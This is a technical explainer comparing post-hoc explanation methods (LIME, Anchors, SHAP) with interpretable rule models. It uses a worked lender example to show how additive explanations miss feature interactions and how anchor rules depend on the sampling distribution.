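# Explaining a Black Box with Rules or Letting a Rule Model Decide

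## Two ways to give reasons for a model's decision

Machine-learning models now help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and which patients are at risk. People they turn down may ask why, and so may officials who have to act on their output. Often nobody can answer by looking at the model, because it is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend, such as a deep neural network, or kept secret by its owner. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner does not publish it.

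A company can supply the missing reasons in two ways. It can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explainer, such as LIME or Anchors, which is a separate program that feeds the finished model many inputs, records the outputs and builds a description from them. Or it can replace the black box with a rule model, a classifier made of if-then rules that a person can read. With an explainer, the black box is still the decision maker (the model whose output people act on), so a mistake in the explanation doesn't change the decision. With a rule model, the rules that the applicant reads are the ones that turned the application down, even if they are bad rules.

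Names for the two approaches vary, and some authors use the same word in opposite ways. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) call a transparent decision maker "explainable by design". Rudin calls it "interpretable" and uses "explainable" for a black box with an explainer attached. In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) build rule models by evolutionary search and reserve "explainable" for models whose inner workings are open to view. A label such as "explainable AI" therefore doesn't specify whether a transparent model or a black box makes the decision.

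### A lender with two rules

Suppose a lender looks at three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: a late payment on record, high debt, and a new job. The lender refuses if

(late payment AND high debt) OR (new job AND NOT high debt)

and accepts everyone else. Three facts allow eight kinds of applicant.

| Late payment | High debt | New job | Decision | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refuse | late payment AND high debt |
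| yes | yes | no | refuse | late payment AND high debt |
| no | yes | yes | accept | none |
| no | yes | no | accept | none |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | new job AND NOT high debt |
| no | no | yes | refuse | new job AND NOT high debt |
| yes | no | no | accept | none |
| no | no | no | accept | none |

The applicant in the top row has all three traits, and the lender refuses under the late-payment rule. The new-job rule doesn't apply to this person because it covers only people without high debt.

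In this model, debt determines which of the other two traits matters. In the four rows with high debt, the decision depends only on late payment, and in the four rows without high debt, it depends only on the job. The lender refuses two of the four applicants in each group. If only the high debt were removed for the applicant in the top row, the lender would still refuse, because the new-job rule would then apply. Someone who tested this applicant's traits one at a time would conclude that debt made no difference, although it is part of the rule behind the refusal.

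### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

A rule links one or more conditions to an outcome, and it "fires" on an input that meets all its conditions. A classifier also needs a way to handle inputs on which several rules fire or none do. The common forms of rule model differ mainly in how they handle these cases.

In a rule list the order matters: the first rule that fires decides, and a last line catches every remaining case. The lender's policy as a rule list is

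```
IF late payment AND high debt THEN refuse
ELSE IF new job AND NOT high debt THEN refuse
ELSE accept
```

Each rule in a rule list applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, so a reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on reoffending. The first rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. If that rule doesn't apply, the second predicts an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. If neither applies, the third predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

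A rule set has no such order in principle, and several of its rules may fire on the same input. In the rule sets of Shahrzad and colleagues, AND joins the conditions inside a rule, OR joins the rules, and a default rule supplies the answer when no other rule fires. If rules that fire together recommend different actions, a further procedure is needed to choose between them. In some of their tasks, Shahrzad and colleagues carry out only the first recommendation, which in effect turns the set into a list. In others, they choose by a coefficient attached to each recommended action. The lender's two rules cannot conflict, because no applicant both has and lacks high debt, so the list and the set give the same decisions whatever the order of the rules.

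A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an outcome. The lender's tree would start with debt. If debt is high, the next question is about late payments; if not, it is about the job. Each path from the top of the tree to an outcome is a rule, so this tree holds four rules, two ending in refusal and two in acceptance. For this policy, one advantage of the tree over the list is that it visibly places the debt question above the other two.

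### What LIME and Anchors return

LIME and Anchors are local explainers, which describe how a model behaves around one case. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input. A short rule list provides both, since the whole list is the global explanation and the rule that applied to a case is the local one. A local explanation may not hold for other cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that features which matter across the whole model may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. "You were refused because of the late payment" is a fair explanation for the top row of the table, but it would mislead an applicant without high debt.

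LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs near the case and reports the weights, not rules. According to its documentation, the output is a list of pairs, each made of a feature or condition and a number. Surveys and practitioners still mention LIME alongside rule explainers because the conditions it reports for numeric data look like parts of a rule. By default, it cuts each numeric feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the example of a user who learns that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8" is important, where another method would name only feature 3.

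LIME's explanations resemble rules only in their conditions. A rule gives an outcome when all of its conditions hold together, whereas LIME gives each range a positive or negative influence on the prediction, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes it, and the reader has to add up the influences. Bodria and colleagues accordingly classify LIME as "feature importance" and Anchors as "rule-based". The general definition in the 2016 paper allows a decision tree or a rule list in place of the linear model, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models for their experiments, and the software still fits one by default.

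*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule, called an anchor. The rule must be true of the case, and when it holds, the black box must give the same prediction with at least a chosen probability, set at 0.95 in the paper's examples. For the lender's applicant, "late payment AND high debt" qualifies because the lender refuses in both rows of the table where those traits occur together. In one of the paper's examples, a sentiment model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". LIME gives each word its own weight, so a reader who saw "not" count as positive in that sentence would wrongly expect it to count as positive before "good".

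### When features act jointly

The two words in that example interact, and so do debt and late payment. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The standard formal version is that of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Write *a* and *b* for the two features and *c* for all the others. Then *a* and *b* do not interact in a model *F* if there are functions *g* and *h* such that

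F(a, b, c) = g(b, c) + h(a, c)

where *g* ignores *a* and *h* ignores *b*. If no such pair of functions exists, the features interact. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, state the same condition for larger groups: three features interact jointly if no sum of three functions, each ignoring one of them, reproduces the model.

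The lender's policy makes a convenient test. Let *F* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and let L, D and N be 1 when the applicant has a late payment, high debt or a new job. Because the two rules never fire together, joining them with OR is the same as adding them:

F = L × D + N × (1 − D)

Late payment and new job do not interact in *F*, since the left-hand term does not contain the job and the right-hand term does not contain the late payment. Late payment and debt do interact, because adding a late payment changes *F* by 1 when debt is high and by 0 when it is not. Without an interaction, *F* would be the sum of a part without L and a part without D. Adding a late payment could then change only the part without D, so the change would be the same at any level of debt. The same reasoning shows that new job and debt interact. No term multiplies all three traits, so the three have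 no joint interaction.

Checking which features share a rule is an unreliable way to find interactions, because it can miss real ones and suggest false ones. If a policy refuses anyone with a late payment OR a new job, each rule has only one condition, but the two traits interact because a late payment changes the decision only for people without a new job. Friedman and Popescu warn that in a model that adds up many rules, those involving the same features can cancel each other's interactions. For example, adding "late payment AND high debt" to "late payment AND NOT high debt" gives "late payment", so debt has no effect.

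Friedman and Popescu therefore measure interactions on the whole model. They set two features to chosen values, let the remaining features vary as they do in the data, and take the average prediction, called partial dependence. Their statistic, H², is the share of the variation in this joint average that the two features' separate averages do not account for. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average refusal rate is one half for people with neither a late payment nor high debt, one half for those with only a late payment, zero for those with only high debt, and one for those with both. H² is 0.5 for this pair of features and zero for late payment and new job. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) uses the joint average to define an interaction as well as to measure it. This definition is somewhat looser, because an interaction that runs in opposite directions in two halves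 of the data can disappear in the average.

When a feature interacts with no other, one can study its effect separately from the rest, as *Function Trees* (2024) notes, and explaining it by itself leaves nothing out. Tsang and colleagues observed that LIME and the other most popular explainers of the time scored features only one by one, while the best-performing models owed part of their accuracy to interactions.

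### Agreeing with a model and describing its computation

The usual measure of an explanation is its fidelity, or how often its predictions agree with the model's outputs. This requires an explanation that makes predictions, so the measure suits a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to another model's outputs. An early example is the algorithm TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports the tree's fidelity separately from its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with its network on only 85.7%.

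Faithfulness to the computation is a different property, which an explanation has if it names the features and combinations that the model used. The surrogate "refuse if late payment" matches the lender in six of the eight rows of the table, a fidelity of 75%. If, among the people who really apply, everyone with a late payment also has a new job and nobody else does, only four of the rows occur. The surrogate matches all four, so its fidelity is 100%. But it still mentions neither debt nor the job, and the lender's policy uses both. If someone with a late payment, modest debt and a long-held job then applied, the surrogate would predict a refusal, but the lender would accept.

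Rudin gives the higher-stakes example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. The model may not use race, but because race is correlated with both inputs, an explanation based on race could match its predictions fairly well.

The literature does not keep "fidelity" and "faithfulness" distinct. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the case being explained, which is fidelity. Bodria and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a test that removes features and measures how the model's performance falls. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore unclear unless it specifies the test used.

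### From rule extraction to the case against explaining

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks well before LIME; Craven and Shavlik cite work from 1988. Many of the early methods translated a network unit by unit, which worked well only if its connections were sparse or its units behaved like switches. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun instead analysed the network as a whole and obtained rules that provably hold for it, but the lists of rules could be very long. For a network that modelled a robot arm, about 11 rules covered half of the possible joint positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules would ever exist for arbitrary networks.

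In TREPAN, from the same period, Craven and Shavlik accepted an approximate description of the network to keep it short, capping their trees at 15 internal nodes. Because the method only queries the network, it could in principle describe any other opaque model too. By December 1995 there was enough work of this kind for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995).

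In 2016, LIME explained one prediction at a time instead of describing the whole model. Anchors returned to rules in 2018, again for single predictions. In that paper, Ribeiro and colleagues argued against both older alternatives. They wrote that a simple imitation of an entire black box cannot fully capture it, and that users cannot tell where the imitation fails. They considered rule models that make the decisions themselves unsuited to text and images, and often not accurate enough in other domains.

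Rudin's paper, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, called on people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Its central factual claim is that simpler models often predict about as well as black boxes on structured data with meaningful features. For that kind of data, at least, this contradicts the view in the Anchors paper.

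## Fitting a LIME explanation and what it leaves out

LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the case, records the black box's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. It needs only these outputs from the black box, so it works for any classifier, but each step involves a choice that affects the fitted weights.

### From one case to a list of weights

A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME therefore describes the case as a string of ones and zeros, which Ribeiro and colleagues call its interpretable representation. For text, each position stands for a word, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. For an image, each position stands for a patch of similar pixels, which LIME can grey out. For a table of numbers, a position is 1 if the feature lies in the same range as in the original case. With all three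 kinds of data, the original case is a string of ones.

LIME then samples altered versions. In the 2016 paper, it picks at random how many ones to keep, and then which ones. It turns the resulting string *z′* back into an ordinary input *z* and queries the black box for *f(z)*, usually the probability of the class in question. Samples close to the case *x* count for more, through the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

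where *D* is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ confines the fit to the immediate surroundings of the case, and a large one treats all samples nearly alike.

The explanation is the simple model *g* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the samples. The squared term is the gap between the black box's output and the simple model's output, and large gaps near the case add the most to the sum. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more, so K caps the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. LIME instead selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then fits their weights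 by least squares.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the black box, not on the size of the data set. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

### A fit to the lender's policy

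Take the applicant who has all three traits: a late payment (L), high debt (D) and a new job (N). Switching traits off in every combination gives the eight kinds of applicant that the lender's policy distinguishes. If all eight count equally and there is no cap on length, least squares gives

g = 0.5 × L + 0.5 × N

Because the eight combinations are balanced, each trait's weight is the refusal rate with the trait minus the refusal rate without it. The lender refuses three of the four applicants with a late payment and one of the four without, so a late payment has a weight of 0.5. The figures for a new job are the same. For debt, the two rates are equal, so its weight is zero. The intercept is also zero.

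| Late payment | New job | Lender, high debt | Lender, no high debt | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fit is exact when late payment and new job are both present or both absent. When only one is present, the decision depends on debt, and the fit returns 0.5 for both refusals and acceptances. Its mean squared error is 0.125 and the variance of the decisions is 0.25, so it explains half the variance.

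As an explanation for this applicant's refusal, the fit is wrong about two of the three traits. It gives no weight to high debt, which is one of the two conditions in the rule that led to the refusal. It also gives the job as much weight as the late payment, even though the new-job rule did not apply.

A tighter neighbourhood removes most of the irrelevant new job's weight but still gives none to debt. Suppose each trait independently keeps the applicant's value with probability *p*, so a higher *p* means samples closer to the case. Adding a late payment changes the decision only when debt is high, which happens in a share *p* of the samples, so its weight is *p*. A new job matters only when debt is not high, so its weight is 1 − *p*. Adding high debt changes the refusal rate from the share of samples with a new job to the share with a late payment. Both shares are *p*, so the weight of debt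 stays at zero. At *p* = 0.9, the weights for late payment, new job and debt are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

The zero does not depend on independent sampling either. It holds for any sampling and weighting that treat the three traits alike. If late payment has weight *a* and new job has weight 1 − *a*, the error of the fit is

F − g = (L − N) × (D − a)

Swapping late payment and new job reverses the sign of this error. The errors therefore cancel, both over all samples and among those with high debt, so a weight for debt could not reduce them. Choosing *a* to suit the sampling accounts for the other two traits. Debt can get a weight if the sampler keeps late payments and new jobs with different probabilities, *q* and *r*. With independent sampling, that weight is *q* − *r*, which reflects the sampler and not the lender.

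### Why one weight per feature is too few

In an additive model, adding a trait always changes the output by the same amount. In the lender's policy, adding high debt changes the outcome by L − N, which is +1 for someone with a late payment but no new job, −1 for someone with a new job but no late payment, and 0 for everyone else. A single weight for high debt has to represent all of these effects, which average to zero here.

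When the effects do not oppose each other, the weights instead split the interaction between the traits. For a policy with the single rule "late payment AND high debt", the equally weighted fit is 0.5 × L + 0.5 × D − 0.25. Each trait gets a weight of 0.5, although neither leads to a refusal on its own. The fit also gives 0.25 to someone with only one of the traits, whom the lender would never refuse.

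Another popular explainer, SHAP, has the same limitation. It gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the change in output when the feature joins a set of other features, averaged over all such sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating these values, as LIME's regression with one particular kernel and no complexity penalty. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove how such values handle interactions: each feature receives its own coefficient plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Multiplied out, the lender's formula is

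F = N + L × D − N × D

Late payment gets ½ from its product with debt. New job gets 1 − ½ = ½. Debt gets ½ − ½ = 0.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives another example of unearned weight like that of the new job. In its model, the sign of one feature determines which of two pairs of other features counts. When only the first pair counts, the Shapley values of the second pair are generally not zero, because they average over inputs where the second pair does count. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also struggles to identify the features that matter locally in this model. The difficulty is not confined to models built to show it. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared several additive explainers, including LIME and SHAP, with known correct answers on thousands of synthetic problems. Every explainer disagreed more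 with the correct answers as interactions became more numerous and involved more features.

### What LIME computes on tabular data

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the default software computes when all features are numeric. For each feature of each sample, it picks one of the four ranges, or bins, with equal probability and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Because it draws each feature separately, the samples don't preserve correlations in the training data. The weight of a sample is exp(−*k* / 2ν²), where *k* is the number of features that fall outside the case's bins. The default width is ν = √(0.75*d*) for *d* features.

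These settings make the explanation much less local than the name LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suggests. A sampled feature stays in the case's bin only one time in four. A sample that falls outside the case's bin on every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that falls inside it on every feature. For three yes-or-no traits like the lender's, drawn with even chances, the default weighting is equivalent to raising *p* from 0.5 to about 0.56.

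As the number of samples grows, the weights settle at values for which Garreau and von Luxburg give an explicit formula. With a wide kernel it reduces to a subtraction:

weight of feature j = (mean output when j is in the case's bin) − (mean output when j is in another bin)

Both means are over everything the sampler does to the other features. This is the same calculation that gave debt its zero.

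If a model has no interactions, meaning it is a sum of one-feature functions, the weight of each feature depends only on that feature's function. For a linear model, the weight is proportional to the true coefficient. A feature that the model never uses gets a weight of zero, up to sampling noise, even if other features interact. The new job still gets a weight in the explanation for the lender's applicant because the policy uses the job for other people.

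When a model is a product of one-feature functions, LIME gives each feature a weight that depends on its own function, multiplied by a constant that all the features share. With a wide kernel, that constant depends on the other features' averages over the samples, not their values in the case being explained. Under the rule "late payment AND high debt", a late payment therefore gets a weight of 0.5 whether or not the applicant has high debt, even though it makes no difference for an applicant without high debt.

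The result for products extends to decision trees, because a tree divides the inputs into boxes and each box is a product of conditions. A feature's weight reflects the difference between the tree's average output in boxes that line up with the case on that feature and its average output in the rest. A box that lines up on one feature may be far from the case on all the others. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function of two features that was flat except for one bump. At points far from the bump but level with it on one feature, LIME gave that feature a large positive weight, even though the tree's output was flat around those points. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because boxes then line up with the case less often.

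### Bins, kernel width and chance

Two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model treats them differently, while nearly identical cases on either side of a bin edge can get quite different explanations. The number of bins also affects the explanation. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the model was linear in ten features and the data were spread evenly from −10 to 10. Changing from four bins to five pushed all ten weights close to zero. The case lay in the middle bin of five, where the mean value of a feature equals the average of the other bins' means, so subtracting one from the other gives zero however large the true coefficient is.

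Changing the kernel width can even reverse an explanation. For a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg plotted the weights of four features against the width. The weights vanished at very small widths and stabilized at large ones, but in between, one of them changed sign, so a user's choice of width could determine whether that feature appeared to raise or lower the prediction. They advise large widths and consider the default satisfactory, which means accepting an explanation that is hardly local. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), analyzed a slightly different version of the algorithm and showed that poor settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

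Even with fixed settings, LIME's samples differ from run to run, so its explanations of the same prediction can differ too. In a test on breast cancer data reported in *S-LIME* (2021), LIME explained one prediction 100 times and consistently selected only three features, while the rest varied considerably. The paper attributes the variation to the random samples and to the lasso, which can select spurious features. *Explainability Fact Sheets* adds a source specific to tabular data, the random draw of a value within each bin. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes calling explanations stable only if repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants, still lists stability among the challenges.

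A fixed random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. Drawing more samples requires more queries and reduces the noise, but the weights then approach the values in the formula. A short run on the lender's policy might by chance give debt a small positive or negative weight, and a longer run would bring that weight closer to zero.

### Adding the interactions back

Defenders of LIME can reply that the linear form is a simplification the method doesn't require. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They kept the linear form because it worked well in their experiments, where it recovered over 90% of the features used by two kinds of transparent model. They also suggested measuring the fit on the samples, showing the result to the user and choosing the type of surrogate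 accordingly. For the lender, that check would give a useful warning that half the variance is unexplained, but it wouldn't identify debt as the missing trait.

One remedy is to use a different surrogate. A decision tree with four outcomes reproduces the lender's policy in all eight cases. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a tree-like neural model, and a variant called Q-LIME, listed in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), uses a quadratic one. The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) matched the black box's outputs near the case with significantly lower error than LIME on every data set and classifier tested. A closer match improves fidelity, but the explanation is more complicated.

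An explanation can also keep the sum and add products of features to it. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) proposed a method that detects interactions for a single prediction. A more systematic version is the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, which *TT-FSI* (2026) defines as the set of scores that gives the best polynomial approximation up to a chosen order. If the model has no interactions above that order, the approximation is exact. At order two, the lender's explanation becomes +1 for new job, +1 for late payment with high debt, and −1 for new job with high debt. For the applicant with all three traits, the scores add up to 1, a refusal. Debt now reappears in the explanation, but the reader has to work out that the first and third scores cancel for this person and leave only the late-payment rule.

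The number of scores grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a complete explanation of order three has 1,350 scores. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, the regression needs more samples than there are scores, and its running time includes a term proportional to the cube of the number of scores. Adding all pairs to 20 single-feature scores gives 210 scores and makes that term more than a thousand times larger, though queries to the black box usually take up most of the time. Including only some interactions keeps the fit manageable. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reports that with 10,000 samples, adding influential interactions made its estimates much more accurate, while adding too many led to overfitting.

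Some methods fit interactions but don't report them. PolySHAP and the odd estimator use the interaction terms to calculate ordinary Shapley values more accurately, then return one number per feature. For the lender, calculating these values exactly again gives zero for debt.

Calculating interaction scores exactly requires the black box's output for every subset of the features, which for 30 features is about a billion subsets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, instead fit an ensemble of trees to a sample of those outputs and calculate the trees' interactions exactly and quickly. Their method, ProxySHAP, had the lowest error in a benchmark covering 54 data sets. The trees are themselves a surrogate, so their errors carry over into the scores. These errors can be corrected, but the correction's variance grows steeply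 with the order of the interaction, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Small problems take little computing time. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, scored all pairs of eight features in roughly 0.1 to 2 seconds per case with methods that work on any model.

An interaction score still does not show which rule the model uses. In Oh's example, two features are each high half the time. Under the rule "either is high", a case with both high has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Under "both are high", a case with only one high has 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The scores are the same, although in the first case each feature makes the other unnecessary and in the second the low feature blocks the high one. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap by plotting the form of an interaction between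 two features as well as its strength. The method is less reliable when features are strongly correlated or when more than two interact.

Oh proposes labeling how each feature acts in a prediction. The method compares the feature's average effect when added to other people's data with its effect in the case itself, and checks whether the remaining features would produce the same outcome without it. A feature is labeled "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect and "redundant" if the other features can replace it. On models trained on data with known logic, the labels were right in 86 to 88% of cases, but only about three quarters of the time for redundant and blocked features. On real data, about half of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

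Oh's definitions, applied to the lender's applicant with the eight kinds of applicant as the comparison group, classify late payment as "amplified" and new job as "redundant", although LIME scores the two equally. High debt is "inactive" because its average effect is zero both in other people's data and in the applicant's own. Only the pairwise score of 0.25 for late payment with high debt shows that debt contributed to the refusal.

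## Finding an anchor and what its guarantee covers

An anchor puts features that act together in one rule, so the reader has no scores to add up. It also shows where it applies. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, LIME's positive weight for "not" in the "not bad" review doesn't show where else "not" counts as positive. The anchor, "not" with "bad", covers only reviews that contain both words. A "not good" review gets its own anchor, "not" with "good", for a negative rating.

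### Precision and coverage

Let *x* be the case, *f* the black box and *A* a rule, with A(z) = 1 when an input *z* meets all of the rule's conditions. Let *D* be the perturbation distribution, from which the explainer draws altered versions of the case. Two quantities describe a rule:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), for z drawn from D with the rule's conditions held true

cov(A) = P(A(z) = 1), for z drawn from D without restriction

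Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the case. Coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if it is true of *x* and its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. Because the explainer can only query the black box, it has to estimate precision from samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow a small risk δ of misjudging a rule. The search problem is then

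maximize cov(A) over rules true of x, subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Without the coverage term, a useless rule could solve the problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Nothing Else Matters*, a short forerunner of the Anchors paper, that a rule so specific that only the explained case meets it is perfectly precise but useless. They looked for the shortest rule with the required precision. Short rules usually have wide coverage, but one rare condition can cover fewer inputs than two common ones. The Anchors paper instead maximizes coverage directly.

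An exact solution is feasible only for small problems. Each condition can be in the rule or out of it, so a case with 12 features has 4,096 possible rules and a case with 30 has more than a billion. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that the smallest sufficient set of features for a single prediction is hard even to approximate, even for a simple kind of distribution.

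### Growing the rule

The search starts from the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition per round. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It extends every rule kept from the previous round by each condition of the case that the rule lacks. It drops any extended rule whose coverage is no wider than that of the best anchor found so far, since further conditions can only shrink coverage.
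2. It samples inputs for the remaining candidates and keeps the *B* rules that appear most precise. This group is the "beam".
3. It goes on sampling for each rule in the beam until it can tell whether the rule's precision is above or below τ. A rule that passes becomes the best anchor if its coverage is the widest so far.

When no candidates are left, the program returns the best anchor.

Most of the computation goes into querying the black box, and a fixed number of samples per rule would be too many for some rules and too few for others. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the program draws one input that satisfies the rule and queries the black box. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the one for the case being explained and 0 if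 it doesn't. A rule's average reward estimates its precision.

KL-LUCB, the algorithm that allocates the pulls, keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) traces the LUCB part ("Lower and Upper Confidence Bounds") to a 2012 algorithm. "KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and sets the width of the bounds. To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest average and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. A similar procedure picks the best *B*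 rules.

The number of queries depends heavily on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. For one rule checked once, with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, 59 samples are enough if every sampled input gets the same prediction as the case, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 would produce 59 matches in a row less than 5% of the time. If 98% of the samples match, KL-type bounds need roughly 250 samples, and at 96% they need roughly 2,700. The search requires more because it compares many rules many times. The 2016 forerunner used Hoeffding bounds, which are looser near 100% and would need about 600 samples even if all of them matched.

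With *B* = 1, the search is greedy. It keeps only the most precise rule in each round and can't undo a bad choice, which is likely when features interact. Suppose a lender refused people who had both a late payment and high debt, or neither. If half of applicants have each trait, independently of the other, neither condition alone would raise precision above one half. Precision would then give a greedy search no basis for picking either condition, although together they determine the decision. A wider beam makes it more likely that one of them is kept for the next round.

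Ribeiro and colleagues used τ = 0.95, *B* = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and left the effect of these choices to future work. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*, a documentation page for the explanation library Alibi, lists looser settings for tables. The threshold is the same, but δ is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.15 and the beam size is 1, which makes the search greedy.

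### Anchors for the lender's applicant

The applicant in the earlier example has a late payment, high debt and a new job, and the lender refuses the application under the rule "late payment AND high debt". With so few traits, we can calculate the exact precision and coverage of every possible anchor. The table lists them for two perturbation distributions. In both, the traits are independent, half of the sampled applicants have a late payment, and half have a new job. In one distribution 50% of the sampled applicants have high debt, and in the other 96% do.

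| Rule for refusal | Precision, 50% high debt | Coverage, 50% high debt | Precision, 96% high debt | Coverage, 96% high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty rule) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| late payment | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| high debt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| new job | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| late payment AND high debt | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 |
| late payment AND new job | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
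| high debt AND new job | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.24 |

When half the sampled applicants have high debt, all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. No single condition reaches a precision of 0.95. For example, someone with a late payment but neither of the other traits is accepted. Two pairs reach a precision of 1, each with a coverage of 0.25. "Late payment AND high debt" is one of the lender's own rules. "Late payment AND new job" is not, but every possible applicant with both traits is refused, because the late payment leads to a refusal if debt is high and the new job does if it isn't. This pair takes one condition from each of the lender's rules and leaves out debt, which determines which rule applies.

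The two pairs have equal precision and coverage, so the search has no basis for choosing the lender's own rule. A greedy search is more likely to return the other pair, "late payment AND new job". It starts with either late payment or new job, which are tied at 0.75. If it starts with new job, only adding late payment reaches the threshold, but if it starts with late payment, either addition does. If ties are broken evenly at random, the search returns "late payment AND new job" in three runs out of four.

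This is an improvement on LIME, which gave debt a weight of zero whatever the sampling rate for the applicant's traits. Either anchor predicts refusals without error wherever it applies. But a precise anchor isn't necessarily faithful to the computation, and an applicant who received the late-payment-and-new-job anchor would reasonably conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal. The applicant might also expect to be accepted after a few more years in the job, but the lender's late-payment rule would still lead to a refusal. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a decision, and removing one of them won't necessarily reverse it.

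When 96% of the sampled applicants have high debt, the anchor becomes "late payment" alone and the interaction disappears from the explanation, even though the lender's policy hasn't changed. Late payment alone now has a precision of 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, which passes the threshold, and it has wider coverage than any pair that passes. Its precision is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the share of samples with high debt, so the switch happens once *d* reaches 90%.

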